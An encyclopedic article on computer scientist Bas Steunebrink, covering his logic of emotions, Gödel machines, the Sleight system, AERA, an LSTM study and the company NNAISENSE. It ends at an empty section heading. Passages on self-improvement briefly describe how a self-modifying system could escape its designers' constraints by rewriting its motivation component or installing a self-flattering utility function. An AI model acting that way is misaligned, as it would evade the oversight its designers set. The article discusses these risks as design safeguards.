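# Bas Steunebrink: from a logic of emotions at Utrecht to self-improving AI at IDSIA and NNAISENSE

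## Career from Utrecht to NNAISENSE

Bas Steunebrink is a Dutch computer scientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn many kinds of tasks. He earned his doctorate at Utrecht University in 2010 with a thesis on the logic of emotions, then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, and in 2014 co-founded the company NNAISENSE. Since his doctorate, much of his research has been on programs that modify themselves. He has also proposed that people could make such programs safe by teaching and testing them, somewhat as they raise children.

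Steunebrink came to both emotions and self-modifying code by asking how an agent can act competently when it never has enough time, energy or information. The biographical note that opens Muehlhauser's October 2013 interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, describes a "continuing quest" for practical ways in which intelligent agents can deal with limits on time and resources, and presents his thesis on emotions as part of that quest. Three years later, in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he told Kumar (2016) that machines will always lack the energy, time and inputs they would need "to do the optimal thing."

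### Bounded rationality and recursive self-improvement

In 1957, Herbert Simon called the condition Steunebrink describes "bounded rationality". A boundedly rational agent acts as well as it can with insufficient time, memory, computing power and knowledge. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a technical report that Steunebrink co-wrote, combines Simon's idea with that of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. The report concludes that designers cannot expect optimal behavior from such a system, only its best effort given its current knowledge and remaining resources.

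This matters because much of machine learning theory is about optimal behavior. In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) take the example of Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. Q-learning has been proven to converge on the best possible policy under certain assumptions, but the proof sets no limit on how long this takes, so a method without any such guarantee may have a better answer by the deadline. They criticize AIXI, a mathematical model of the most intelligent possible decision-maker, more strongly. No computer can run AIXI, and a computable variant suffers from an exponential slowdown that rules out timely decisions in most interesting settings.

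The same authors count energy, input and time as the three basic resources. They include input because no machine can observe the whole world at once, so it must choose what to attend to. They measure time by a clock outside the machine, not by counting processor cycles, so their measure includes the effects of hardware speed and of slowdowns that the usual analysis of algorithms leaves out. An agent fails at a goal as soon as it exceeds its limit on any of the three resources, however good its eventual answer would have been.

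The later work also needs the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses what it already knows to make better and better changes to itself. A program that gets better at sorting mail has only learned a task, but if it finds a better way to detect its own mistakes, it will also learn the next task faster, and the gain can compound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" designing still better machines, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the distinction between improving at a task and improving the capacity to improve. It also names the strictest mathematical version, the Gödel machine of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later became Steunebrink's superior at IDSIA.

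The word "bounded" in the title of the 2013 report marks a more modest ambition than the explosion of intelligence that Good expected. Nivel and colleagues want the system's mission, including the constraints its designers impose, to limit what it does. They also want to prevent the system from changing some of its own parts, above all the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could rewrite this part could escape the constraints. Any physical machine is also limited by its processor, memory, time and knowledge.

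Theory published since then gives some support to keeping the two ambitions apart. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result that a system which only revises itself internally, a finite number of times, stays within its current computational layer. The result depends on its modeling assumptions, but the survey uses it to draw a helpful distinction between "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" systems. Internal revision supports only the first claim. The survey also cites Zenil's argument that language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they gain a way of building symbolic models or keep receiving signal from outside. The machines Steunebrink has in mind are supposed to keep learning from the world after they leave the laboratory, so this restriction affects them less, and their main constraint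 is a shortage of resources.

### Utrecht and IDSIA

Steunebrink's publications begin in 2007, when he was working on his doctorate. The first entry in the csauthors.net bibliography *Bas R. Steunebrink* is a paper on a logic of emotions for intelligent agents, presented at that year's AAAI conference. In the following years he also published work on programming languages for software agents and on the architecture of a companion robot. His dissertation, *The logical structure of emotions* (Steunebrink, 2010), is dated April 27, 2010; John-Jules Meyer and Mehdi Dastani supervised it. It translates a psychological theory of emotions into a formal language for specifying agents. According to the abstract, emotions help people decide by fixing their attention on what is important and cutting off unpromising lines of reasoning, and robots and virtual characters could use similar heuristics because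 they also have to act with limited resources.

After Utrecht, he joined Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He published a paper on a family of Gödel machine implementations in 2011. In 2012 he published first experiments with PowerPlay, a scheme in which a program keeps inventing new problems and adding them to its repertoire. By the time of the 2013 interview, he had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself.

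Meanwhile he was taking part in the European project HumanObs, short for "Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation", which Reykjavik University coordinated from January 2009 to June 2012. The project data sheet *HUMANOBS* lists a European Commission contribution of 2,025,000 euros toward a total cost of about 3.1 million. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the goal was a virtual television host that would learn social skills by watching and imitating people. It would eventually be able to interview guests through speech and gesture and carry a ten-minute program about as well as an average human presenter. The applicants estimated that programming those skills by hand could take decades of person-years.

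Steunebrink worked on HumanObs with Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel, both of Reykjavik University. The project produced AERA, an architecture for a system that learns by building and testing small models of its experience. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink described working on both AERA and the Gödel machine as "hedging my bets". The two designs rest on nearly opposite views of when a program should be allowed to change itself.

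The paper on resource-bounded machines, which describes how AERA could be driven to use its resources better and better, won the $1,000 Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea at the 2013 AGI conference. Steunebrink shared the prize with Koutník, Thórisson, Nivel and Schmidhuber. According to the AGI Conference, it went to the most creative, innovative, interesting and scientifically plausible idea about achieving AGI, while a separate prize rewarded the paper of highest overall quality. The award is evidence that specialists found the proposal promising, but not that anyone had shown it to work.

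He took on a larger role in that community in 2016. AGI-16's *Last call for papers* lists him and Pei Wang, whose definition of intelligence the AERA group had adopted, as chairs of the program committee. The conference took place in New York from July 16 to 19. Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016) edited its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which contain 24 full papers, 2 short papers and 10 posters selected from 67 submissions. Steunebrink co-wrote three of the papers.

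In the same period the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave him a grant of $196,650 from a program funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The project, "Experience-based AI (EXPAI)", was to produce a method for guiding the growth of self-improving machines. Kumar lists Steunebrink's activities under the grant in 2016: a talk in Phoenix in February, a week of work in Reykjavik with Thórisson and colleagues in May, a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI in Berkeley, and the conference in New York.

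### The LSTM study

Steunebrink also co-wrote a paper at IDSIA on a different subject. "LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey" (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) studied Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks, the kind of neural network for which Schmidhuber's group was best known. Steunebrink was the fourth of five authors, and the journal version appeared in 2017. LSTM networks process sequences such as speech or text one step at a time, and at the time of the study they were the standard tool for doing so. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have since replaced them for most such tasks.

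An LSTM carries information forward in a memory cell, and it updates the cell at each step $t$ by the rule

$$c^t = z^t \odot i^t + c^{t-1} \odot f^t$$

Here $c^t$ is the new content of the cell, $c^{t-1}$ is the old content and $z^t$ is the incoming information. The input gate $i^t$ and the forget gate $f^t$ take values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. The forget gate keeps the old content when it is near 1 and erases it when it is near 0. The cell outputs $y^t = h(c^t) \odot o^t$, where $o^t$ is an output gate and the output activation function $h$ squashes the content into a fixed range.

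Researchers had added several of these parts over the years, often to solve one particular problem, and nobody had checked systematically which of them were useful. The study compared the standard design with eight variants, each differing from it in one respect, on three tasks: classifying short frames of speech by sound, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. It ran 200 trials with randomly chosen settings for each of the 27 combinations of design and task. The 5,400 trials took about a day each on average, or just under 15 years of computing on a single processor. The study then compared the best tenth of the trials in each combination, with the following results.

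| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No output activation function | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No input activation function | worse | worse | no significant change |
| Forget gate tied to input gate ($f^t = 1 - i^t$) | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
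| No direct connections from cell to gates | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |
| Extra connections among the gates | no significant change | no significant change | worse |

None of the variants performed significantly better than the standard design. The forget gate and the output activation function were its critical parts. Greff and colleagues suggest that the activation function matters because, without it, the cell's output can grow without limit and destabilize learning. Of the settings a user picks before training, the learning rate, which determines how large a correction the network makes after each example, mattered by far the most. It accounted for over two thirds of the variation in performance on every task. Momentum, a standard method for smoothing the corrections, accounted for less than one percent.

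These findings show only how the variants compare with one another. On the chorales, the best LSTM in the study fell well short of the best result then published, and the range of learning rates stopped below the ideal values for handwriting and music, as the authors acknowledge. Because the study changed one part at a time, it also does not show what happens when several are removed together. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) calls the study probably one of the most thorough on LSTM architecture, but notes that Greff and colleagues had not tried a network with the forget gate as its only gate.

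### NNAISENSE

Steunebrink founded NNAISENSE with Faustino Gomez, Jonathan Masci and two of his co-authors on the LSTM study, Schmidhuber and Jan Koutník. The Swiss company directory startup.ch lists the founding date as September 2014 and the headquarters as Lugano. Schmidhuber became president and Gomez chief executive, according to PR Newswire's *Alma Mundi Ventures Invests in AI Startup Nnaisense*, an investor's release from about January 2017. Steunebrink continued in academic research after the founding, and Kumar's profile lists him as still a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA in October 2016.

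According to an early company description on the jobs site DataCareer, NNAISENSE had an "ultimate goal of marketing general-purpose AIs" and saw industrial contracts as a way to validate its technology. A later description, on Startupticker, omits that goal. According to this version, the founders formed NNAISENSE to build large neural networks for inspecting, modeling and controlling industrial processes. By then, the company's partners came from industries including steel and glass production, robotics, additive manufacturing and renewable energy.

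The best-documented early project is a model car that parked itself. NNAISENSE and Audi trained a recurrent neural network in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), with raw camera images as its only input. They transferred the network to a physical model car, where it controlled steering, accelerator and brakes and could reach the parking spot from any starting position. They showed the car on stage at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. The claim that this was the first use of reinforcement learning to park a vehicle comes from a release by an investor in NNAISENSE. At NIPS a year later, NNAISENSE won "Learning to Run", a contest in making a simulated human body run. At the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2019, it presented work with the German automation company Festo on teaching Festo's robotic hand, the BionicSoftHand, to manipulate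 objects.

None of the accounts of these projects credits Steunebrink personally. He was Director of General Purpose AI. According to an undated author's note, VentureBeat's *Bas Steunebrink*, he led the effort to develop general-purpose AI "of the most pragmatic kind", for automating tasks that humans cannot or must not do. His job title thus still reflected the original ambition after the company had dropped it from its description of itself.

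The German asset manager ACATIS was already using NNAISENSE's programs for financial prediction when Alma Mundi invested. On October 2, 2025, ACATIS (2025) announced that it had acquired the whole company. The purchase gave ACATIS exclusive access to the Large Investing Model, a generative model that NNAISENSE had developed with Alex Graves, formerly of DeepMind, and that predicts coherent market scenarios across several asset classes. Gomez remained chief executive, and the company stayed in Lugano, where its research now serves only ACATIS's portfolio management.

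The announcement does not mention Steunebrink. His last listed publications, including the book *The Road to General Intelligence*, date from 2022, and the public record does not show his current post.

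## A logic of what triggers emotions

Steunebrink formalized the OCC model of emotions in his dissertation and in papers with his supervisors Dastani and Meyer. The model is named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, who published it in 1988. It classifies emotions by what triggers them, not by how they feel or show on a face.

In the OCC model, every emotion is a positive or negative reaction to the consequences of events, to actions, or to objects. People judge consequences by their goals, so winning the lottery brings joy to someone who wants to be rich. They judge actions by their standards, so saving a drowning child brings pride. They judge objects by their tastes, so someone may love an old car. The model further divides these reactions into 22 types. Hope and fear concern prospects, for instance, while pity and gloating concern another person's misfortune. Anger combines disapproval of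 what someone did with distress about the result. Because each emotion is about something in particular, a person can be joyful about new furniture and distressed about the bill.

Steunebrink wanted to express this theory in logic both to give programmers a foundation for building emotions into agents and to analyze the psychology itself. He argued that even an agent that never behaves emotionally could use knowledge of what triggers emotions to take people's feelings into account.

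The OCC model describes emotions in ordinary language, which leaves a programmer with too many open questions. It describes hope as "being pleased about the prospect of a desirable event", but a prospect can be something in the future, such as tomorrow's weather, or something merely uncertain, such as whether a package has already arrived. In *A formal model of emotion triggers* (2011), Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer pointed out that several earlier formalizations, including their own, covered only one of these senses. They also redrew the model's diagram of the emotions so that readers could build each definition from the ones above it. The original diagram grouped satisfaction and disappointment with hope and fear, but the new one treats them as kinds of joy and distress because they are reactions to something that has happened. Ortony and Clore confirmed that the new diagram was accurate.

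### From words to logic in three stages

The formalization has three stages, each more technically detailed than the last. A researcher who prefers a different logic can therefore replace the later stages and keep the classification.

The opening stage is semiformal. It defines each emotion by means of simpler notions, without yet fixing exactly what those notions mean:

$$\mathrm{Joy}^T_i(c) = \mathrm{Pleased}^T_i(c) \land \mathrm{Actual}_i(c)$$

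$$\mathrm{Hope}^T_i(c) = \mathrm{Pleased}^T_i(c) \land \mathrm{Prospective}_i(c)$$

Here $i$ is an agent, $c$ is a consequence of an event and $\land$ means "and". The superscript $T$ stands for "trigger", so the formula is true when the conditions for the emotion hold, whether or not the agent then feels anything. $\mathrm{Pleased}^T_i(c)$ means that the agent perceives $c$ and finds it desirable. Distress and fear have the same form, with "displeased" in place of "pleased".

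Anger needs a reference to the past:

$$\mathrm{Anger}^T_i(j{:}a, c) = \mathrm{Past}\,\mathrm{Reproach}^T_i(j{:}a) \land \mathrm{Past}\,\mathrm{Distress}^T_i(c) \land \mathrm{PerceiveRelated}_i(j{:}a, c)$$

In words, agent $i$ has at some point disapproved of action $a$ by agent $j$, has at some point been distressed about $c$, and now sees that the two are related. The disapproval and the distress can start at different times, as when someone finds a broken window in the morning and learns only in the evening which neighbor was throwing stones. Steunebrink and colleagues reduce all the emotion types to seventeen basic notions in this way.

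Next, they define about half of these notions in dynamic doxastic logic, a logic of beliefs and the actions that change them. In the table, $\varphi$ stands for any statement and $\neg$ means "not".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $B_i\varphi$ | Agent $i$ believes $\varphi$ |
| $[i{:}\alpha]\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds after agent $i$ performs action $\alpha$ |
| $\mathrm{Prev}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ was true in the previous state |
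| $\mathrm{Past}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or was true earlier |
| $\mathrm{Fut}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or may become true |
| $\mathrm{New}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ has just become true: $\varphi \land \neg\mathrm{Prev}\,\varphi$ |
| $\mathrm{BelUpd}_i(\varphi)$ | Agent $i$ has just come to believe $\varphi$: $\mathrm{New}\,B_i\varphi$ |

Time passes in this logic only when some agent acts, so every event is an action, and its consequences are whatever has just become true. A consequence can trigger an emotion only in an agent that has noticed it, so an "actual" consequence is defined as a belief update, $\mathrm{BelUpd}_i(\varphi)$. To cover both senses of "prospect", a consequence counts as "prospective" if the agent has just come to believe that it is not yet true but may become so, or has just become uncertain whether it is true.

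The last stage adds motives, using KARO, a framework that Meyer and others had developed for describing agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. $G_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ has the achievement goal $\varphi$, a state of affairs it wants to bring about. Each goal is a list of simple facts joined by "and", and any part of the list counts as a subgoal. Every subgoal is desirable, and its opposite is undesirable. An agent considers an action praiseworthy if it believes that something desirable came about just as someone performed the action.

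### A worked example: joy, hope and fear

From these definitions the authors derive the conditions for joy and hope in terms of beliefs and goals alone. They leave out the agent's index when only one agent is involved:

$$G\varphi \land \psi \sqsubseteq \varphi \land \mathrm{BelUpd}(\psi) \rightarrow \mathrm{Joy}^T(\psi)$$

$$G\varphi \land \psi \sqsubseteq \varphi \land \mathrm{BelUpd}(\neg\psi \land \mathrm{Fut}\,\psi) \rightarrow \mathrm{Hope}^T(\psi)$$

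The sign $\sqsubseteq$ means "is part of" and the arrow means "implies". If $\psi$ is part of an agent's goal $\varphi$ and the agent has just come to believe $\psi$, this triggers joy about $\psi$. If the agent has instead just come to believe that $\psi$ is not true yet but may become true, this triggers hope. The formulas for distress and fear are the same, except that the belief concerns the opposite of $\psi$.

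For example, a delivery robot might have the goal $p \land c$, where $p$ means that the parcel is delivered and $c$ means that the battery is charged. At the start, the robot believes that a closed bridge makes delivery impossible and that its battery will last.

| What happens | What the robot newly believes | Emotions about the event |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge keeper reopens the bridge | The parcel is not delivered, but it may be | Hope for $p$ |
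| The robot hands over the parcel | The parcel is delivered | Joy about $p$, and satisfaction because it had hoped for $p$ |
| A colleague reports that the way back is steep | The battery is charged, but it may run flat | Fear of $\neg c$ |
| The robot drives until the battery is flat | The battery is not charged | Distress about $\neg c$, and "fears-confirmed" |

A moment after the handover, the robot still believes that it has delivered the parcel, but the belief is no longer new, so it triggers no more joy. If the robot instead leaves the parcel with a neighbor and becomes unsure whether it has reached the addressee, that uncertainty triggers both hope that it has and fear that it has not.

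Steunebrink and his co-authors prove that one consequence cannot trigger both hope and joy in an agent at the same moment, because this would require inconsistent beliefs. Joy and distress about the same consequence can occur together, since the logic allows an agent's goals to conflict. They also prove that if an agent knows it can achieve a goal by some action, performing that action triggers joy about the result, pride in the action and gratification about the two together. This theorem needs six assumptions, including that the action has only one possible outcome, that the agent does not forget the action's results, and that the agent does nothing else at the same time.

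Some consequences of the definitions are less plausible. If someone comes to want a thing that is already true, the logic does not trigger joy, though Steunebrink and his coauthors acknowledge that it should. The test for praiseworthy actions is also crude. They note that it checks only whether the action and the good result coincided, so an agent can be proud of a coincidence. It also judges actions by the agent's goals, while the OCC model judges them mainly by standards, which they leave room to add later.

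### From trigger to feeling

A trigger does not determine how strongly an agent feels an emotion or for how long. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, had proposed a way to add this in 2008. In the OCC model, each triggered emotion has a potential, which depends on factors such as how desirable the event is, and a threshold, which depends on mood. The initial intensity is the potential minus the threshold, or zero if the threshold is higher. The OCC model does not specify how intensity changes afterwards, so the authors supply a curve:

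$$\mathrm{int}(x) = \frac{q}{1 + e^{(x - t_0 - \mu)\delta}} - c$$

Here $x$ is the current time, $q$ the initial intensity, $t_0$ the moment of the trigger, $\mu$ the half-life and $\delta$ the steepness of the decline. The constant $c$ brings the curve down to zero at about $t_0 + 2\mu$. An agent experiences an emotion for as long as its intensity is above zero. An emotion can therefore be triggered without being felt, if the threshold is too high, and an agent can still be angry long after the trigger has passed. Steunebrink and his co-authors call the curve a reasonable default. They do not fit it to measurements of people, and they leave calculating potentials and thresholds to later work.

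This paper also has the best example of using logic to find hidden assumptions. According to Ortony, Clore and Collins, the intensities of hope for an event and fear of its absence should add up to a constant. Steunebrink and colleagues worked out what this requires. The two likelihoods must add up to one, success must be as desirable as failure is undesirable, and likelihood must carry the same weight in hope as in fear. Desirability and the weights must also stay fixed while the agent waits, and the thresholds must be exact opposites. They find these assumptions reasonable, but the original theory did not state them.

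### Emotions as heuristics

In *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents* (2007), Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer explain how emotions could help an agent to decide. They start from the problem that the usual rules of rational choice often leave an agent with several plans that look equally or almost equally good. The agent must also keep deciding whether to continue with its current plan. Their conference paper of the same year, *A Logic of Emotions for Intelligent Agents*, describes emotions as heuristics because they constrain the model of the agent, ruling out some of the decisions that the logic would otherwise permit.

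The technical report shows how this works for hope and fear about a plan $\pi$ for reaching a goal $\kappa$:

$$\mathrm{hope}(\pi, \kappa) \leftrightarrow I(\pi, \kappa) \land \mathrm{Com}(\pi)$$

$$\mathrm{fear}(\pi, \neg\kappa) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{hope}(\pi, \kappa) \land B\langle \mathrm{do}(\pi)\rangle\neg\kappa$$

The double arrow means "exactly when". $I(\pi, \kappa)$ means that the agent believes that it can carry out $\pi$, that $\kappa$ is its goal and that $\pi$ may achieve it. $\mathrm{Com}(\pi)$ means that the agent is committed to the plan, and $\langle \mathrm{do}(\pi)\rangle\neg\kappa$ means that carrying out the plan may leave the goal unachieved. An agent hopes when it intends and is committed to a plan that may work, and it also fears when it believes that the plan may fail. In this early version, hope and fear are states that can last as long as the plan does, whereas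 the later paper treats them as momentary triggers.

Suppose the delivery robot has chosen the route over the bridge but could also go through a tunnel. Without emotions, the logic doesn't determine whether the robot should keep to the bridge or reconsider each time it deliberates. If the robot believes that the bridge route cannot fail, it has hope without fear, and the heuristic requires it to keep its plan. If it believes that the route may fail, it has both emotions, and it must keep the plan while hope is stronger. Once fear is stronger, it must look for an alternative and commit to what it finds.

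Two theorems in the report fit common sense. An agent never fears for a plan whose outcome it can predict exactly, and it neither hopes nor fears when it believes a plan cannot succeed.

It is less clear that emotions contribute much to the agent's decisions. Whoever builds the application must supply the functions for desirability and likelihood, and the choice between keeping and changing a plan depends on them. Under the 2008 assumptions, with equal weights and a neutral mood, fear exceeds hope exactly when failure seems more likely than success. A programmer could write that rule without mentioning emotion. Steunebrink and colleagues argue more broadly that one mechanism could serve several purposes, because agents built alike could predict when a partner is about to abandon a plan, and people would find a robot's behavior easier to understand. The report contains no experiments testing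 these claims. The researchers planned to try the model on the iCat, a cat-shaped robot with an expressive face, and four years later they were still working on an implementation they expected to demonstrate the benefit.

### A rival logic

Another group had meanwhile formalized most of the same theory. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, define 20 of the 22 types, leaving out love and hate because these would need a more expressive logic. Their definition of joy is shorter:

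$$\mathrm{Joy}_i\varphi = \mathrm{Bel}_i\varphi \land \mathrm{Des}_i\varphi$$

In the logic of Adam and colleagues, an agent has joy about $\varphi$ when it believes $\varphi$ and finds it desirable. The belief need not be new, and the logic assumes that desires never change, so joy can last forever. They admit that this is counterintuitive. Steunebrink and colleagues object that the formula describes a state of joy and not what triggers it, although Adam's paper sets out to define triggers.

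The two logics also disagree about hope and fear. In the logic of Adam and colleagues, an agent hopes for $\varphi$ if it desires $\varphi$ and thinks it more probable than not, without being sure. Adam and colleagues prove that nobody can hope for something and fear its opposite at the same time, since $\varphi$ and its opposite cannot both be more probable than not. A patient who thinks her test result will probably be good therefore feels hope and no fear. In Steunebrink's logic, becoming uncertain about the result triggers both. His version is closer to the OCC model, whose rule about how the intensities of hope and fear add up makes sense only if people can feel both at once.

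The rival logic has an advantage in handling pride and shame because it has a separate symbol for ideals, so an agent can be proud of an action that serves none of its own goals. It also requires the success to have been unexpected, so a woman who rescues a drowning child feels pride only if she had thought she would probably fail. Adam and colleagues include this condition because people often obey the law without being proud of it. Steunebrink and colleagues reply that it rules out pride in anything easy. Both arguments have some merit, and the OCC model does not settle the matter because it treats effort as affecting how strong pride is, not whether it arises.

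The rival group had taken their logic further in practice by building an agent on it, with some changes such as added intensities, and asking human users to judge whether its emotions were believable.

### Mood and later work

In Steunebrink's model of intensity, mood appears only as something that shifts the thresholds. In *The Logic of Mood*, a thesis at Utrecht, Bakker (2018) tried to give mood a larger role by combining Steunebrink's logic, an exact formalization of one psychological theory, with ALMA, a working computational model that covers both emotion and mood. Bakker found discrepancies between the two, although both draw on psychological theories. To resolve these discrepancies, Bakker went back to the theories and proposed a new structure for the process that produces emotions.

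What people do about their emotions is harder to formalize than what triggers them. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer published a model of how emotions incline an agent to act, but noted in 2011 that psychology had no classification of these effects as clear as the OCC model's classification of triggers. Dastani continued in this direction with Lorini in *A logic of emotions*, which treats only hope, fear, joy and distress, but covers both how they arise and how they influence an agent's behavior. Like Steunebrink, Dastani and Lorini study emotions because agents have limited resources.

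Other researchers have continued to turn the OCC model into rules that a computer can run. In *A rule-based model of emotion appraisal for narratives* (2020), Lombardo and Osella adapted the model to characters in drama and encoded it in logic clauses. They then used a standard automated reasoner to generate the characters' emotions in sample scenes.

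## Gödel machines and AERA, two designs for self-improvement

At IDSIA, Steunebrink moved from studying how an agent with limited resources makes decisions to studying how it could improve its own program. In 2013 he told Muehlhauser that he was hedging his bets between AERA and "ultimate" learning algorithms such as the Gödel machine. A Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that the change will help, whereas AERA constantly makes small changes to itself and keeps the ones that work.

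### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber proposed a problem solver whose initial software includes a formal description of its hardware and of what counts as success. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

Steunebrink described the design to Muehlhauser as three pieces of software. The Solver does the useful work, such as handling one task after another. The Searcher looks for improvements to any part of the program, including itself. The Scheduler divides the processor's time between the other two. In the initial setup, the Searcher may make a rewrite only if it has a proof that the rewrite is beneficial in the long run, as measured by a utility function that the designers supply at the start.

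Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, restated this rule in a form that is easier to program. The Searcher must prove that one future of the program is better than another:

$$u_{\bar{s}}(s, \{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{rewrite}\}) > u_{\bar{s}}(s, \{\text{carry on}\})$$

Here $s$ is the machine's expected state shortly before time $t$, and $u$ is its expected total reward from then on. The braces contain a continuation, an explicit account of what the program will execute next. On the left, the program waits until $t$ and then rewrites itself, while on the right, the Scheduler continues as before. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof must account for improvements the program might otherwise find.

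The program works out $u$ one instruction at a time:

$$u_{\bar{s}}(s, c) = E\big[\,r_{\bar{s}}(s, \mathit{env}) + E[\,u_{\bar{s}}(s', c')\,]\,\big]$$

In this formula, $c$ is a continuation, $E$ is the expected value, and $r$ is the reward for being in state $s$ in the environment $\mathit{env}$. After the next instruction, the state is $s'$ and the remaining continuation is $c'$. The sum ends when nothing is left to execute.

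The symbol $\bar{s}$ stands for the machine as it is now. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber insist that the machine judge every rewrite by its present utility function. Otherwise, a rewrite could be approved simply because it installs a utility function that rates everything highly. The machine's beliefs about the environment come from $s$ instead, because it may learn something before the rewrite takes place.

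The Searcher can look for a proof in two ways. It can generate a candidate rewrite and test it on a copy of the machine's state until it determines whether the inequality holds or runs out of time. It can also start from axioms and derive theorems until one has the required form. These methods and mixtures of them make up the "family" in the title.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argue that adding a Searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Until the first rewrite, the Searcher uses only a fixed share of the processor's time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. They warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will turn itself into a poor program, because the proof guarantees improvement only as measured by that function.

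### Sleight and the unfinished implementation

A Searcher needs access to the code and state of programs that are still running. Steunebrink built Sleight to experiment safely with such programs. It consists of a compiler, which translates Scheme programs into Sleight code, and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the code.

Code running on Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including the values of all variables and the call stack, which records the procedures under way. Since Sleight assigns all code to variables, a program can also rewrite its own source while running. It can rewrite other programs too, as a Searcher must to improve a Solver. According to Steunebrink, a program can easily cripple itself this way but cannot crash the virtual machine.

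Earlier researchers had pictured such access as a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. To change the rules by which it runs, a program must reach the interpreter above it. That interpreter may have another above it, and in theory the tower has no top. Steunebrink disliked this ideal because if a higher level always determines what the level below it does, the behavior of the whole machine is based on nothing or on itself.

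Sleight uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. The interpreter goes up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from it, and goes down a level by putting its current state on the stack. This imitates the infinite tower without nesting, and Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow". Two experimental languages of the 1980s, Brown and Blond, had already used such a stack. Steunebrink added a way of interrupting programs at very short intervals.

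Steunebrink considered timing important because a machine that can change anything about itself, but only at two o'clock every night, lacks some control over itself. Sleight divides all work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave about 50 million chances per second to start inspecting a program. The program normally stops during the inspection, but a programmer can also let it keep running, in which case it also observes the changes that the inspection itself causes.

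In the 2013 interview, Steunebrink said that the technical problem of letting a system inspect and modify itself at any time "can be considered solved". The proofs were unfinished, and he was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes code inside a program running on Sleight, so that the program could reason about them. He thought theoretical hurdles might arise, such as Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they would have to reason about running code that contains the prover itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organization that published the interview, was collaborating with him on this.

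Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had published another paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in 2012. But in December 2013 Nivel and colleagues, including both men, wrote that no implementation existed yet. Steunebrink had built a platform on which a Gödel machine could run, but not a working Searcher.

### What limited resources demand of a machine

The designers of a Gödel machine must give it a utility function. In the paper on resource-bounded machines, Steunebrink and colleagues tried to derive some of the goals a machine should have from its limited energy, input and time.

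Whatever energy or time a machine saves on its current task is available for later ones. Steunebrink and his co-authors call a machine "efficient" if it reduces its use of energy and "effective" if it reduces its use of time.

A machine cannot store everything it observes, and if it stores nothing, it can only react to the present moment. It therefore has to compress its observations by finding regularities that describe many of them briefly. Steunebrink and colleagues equate this with learning. What the machine learns can save energy and time later, so it has a reason to look for observations it can learn from, a drive they call curiosity. They adopt Schmidhuber's definition, in which the reward depends on how quickly the machine is getting better at compressing what it observes. The machine gets no reward for random noise, which it never gets better at compressing, or for anything it already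 knows perfectly.

AERA can save time through an equivalent of practice as well as through knowledge. A person who has just learned to tie shoelaces may need ten seconds, and getting down to three takes practice rather than more information. Similarly, AERA can find chains of models that have proved useful and reliable, translate them into ordinary compiled code and run that instead. It keeps the original models on disk in case the compiled version starts to malfunction.

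The paper also proposes a daily routine of Work, Play and Dream. During Work, the machine pursues its users' goals with what it already knows. When it has no goals left, it moves to Play and explores out of curiosity, under supervision because it might damage itself or something else. When nobody can supervise it, people disconnect it from the outside world for Dream, during which it processes stored observations and compiles its skills.

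The title *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* is stronger than the paper's argument. Limited resources give designers a good reason to build these drives into a machine, but they do not create the drives, and Steunebrink and colleagues write that the urge to do better "should be implemented". AERA, for example, was built for limited resources, but they acknowledge that it had no mechanism for exploring. The case for curiosity also assumes that the environment has regularities and is not too hostile. The paper reports no experiment in which a machine with these drives outperforms one without them.

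### How AERA learns

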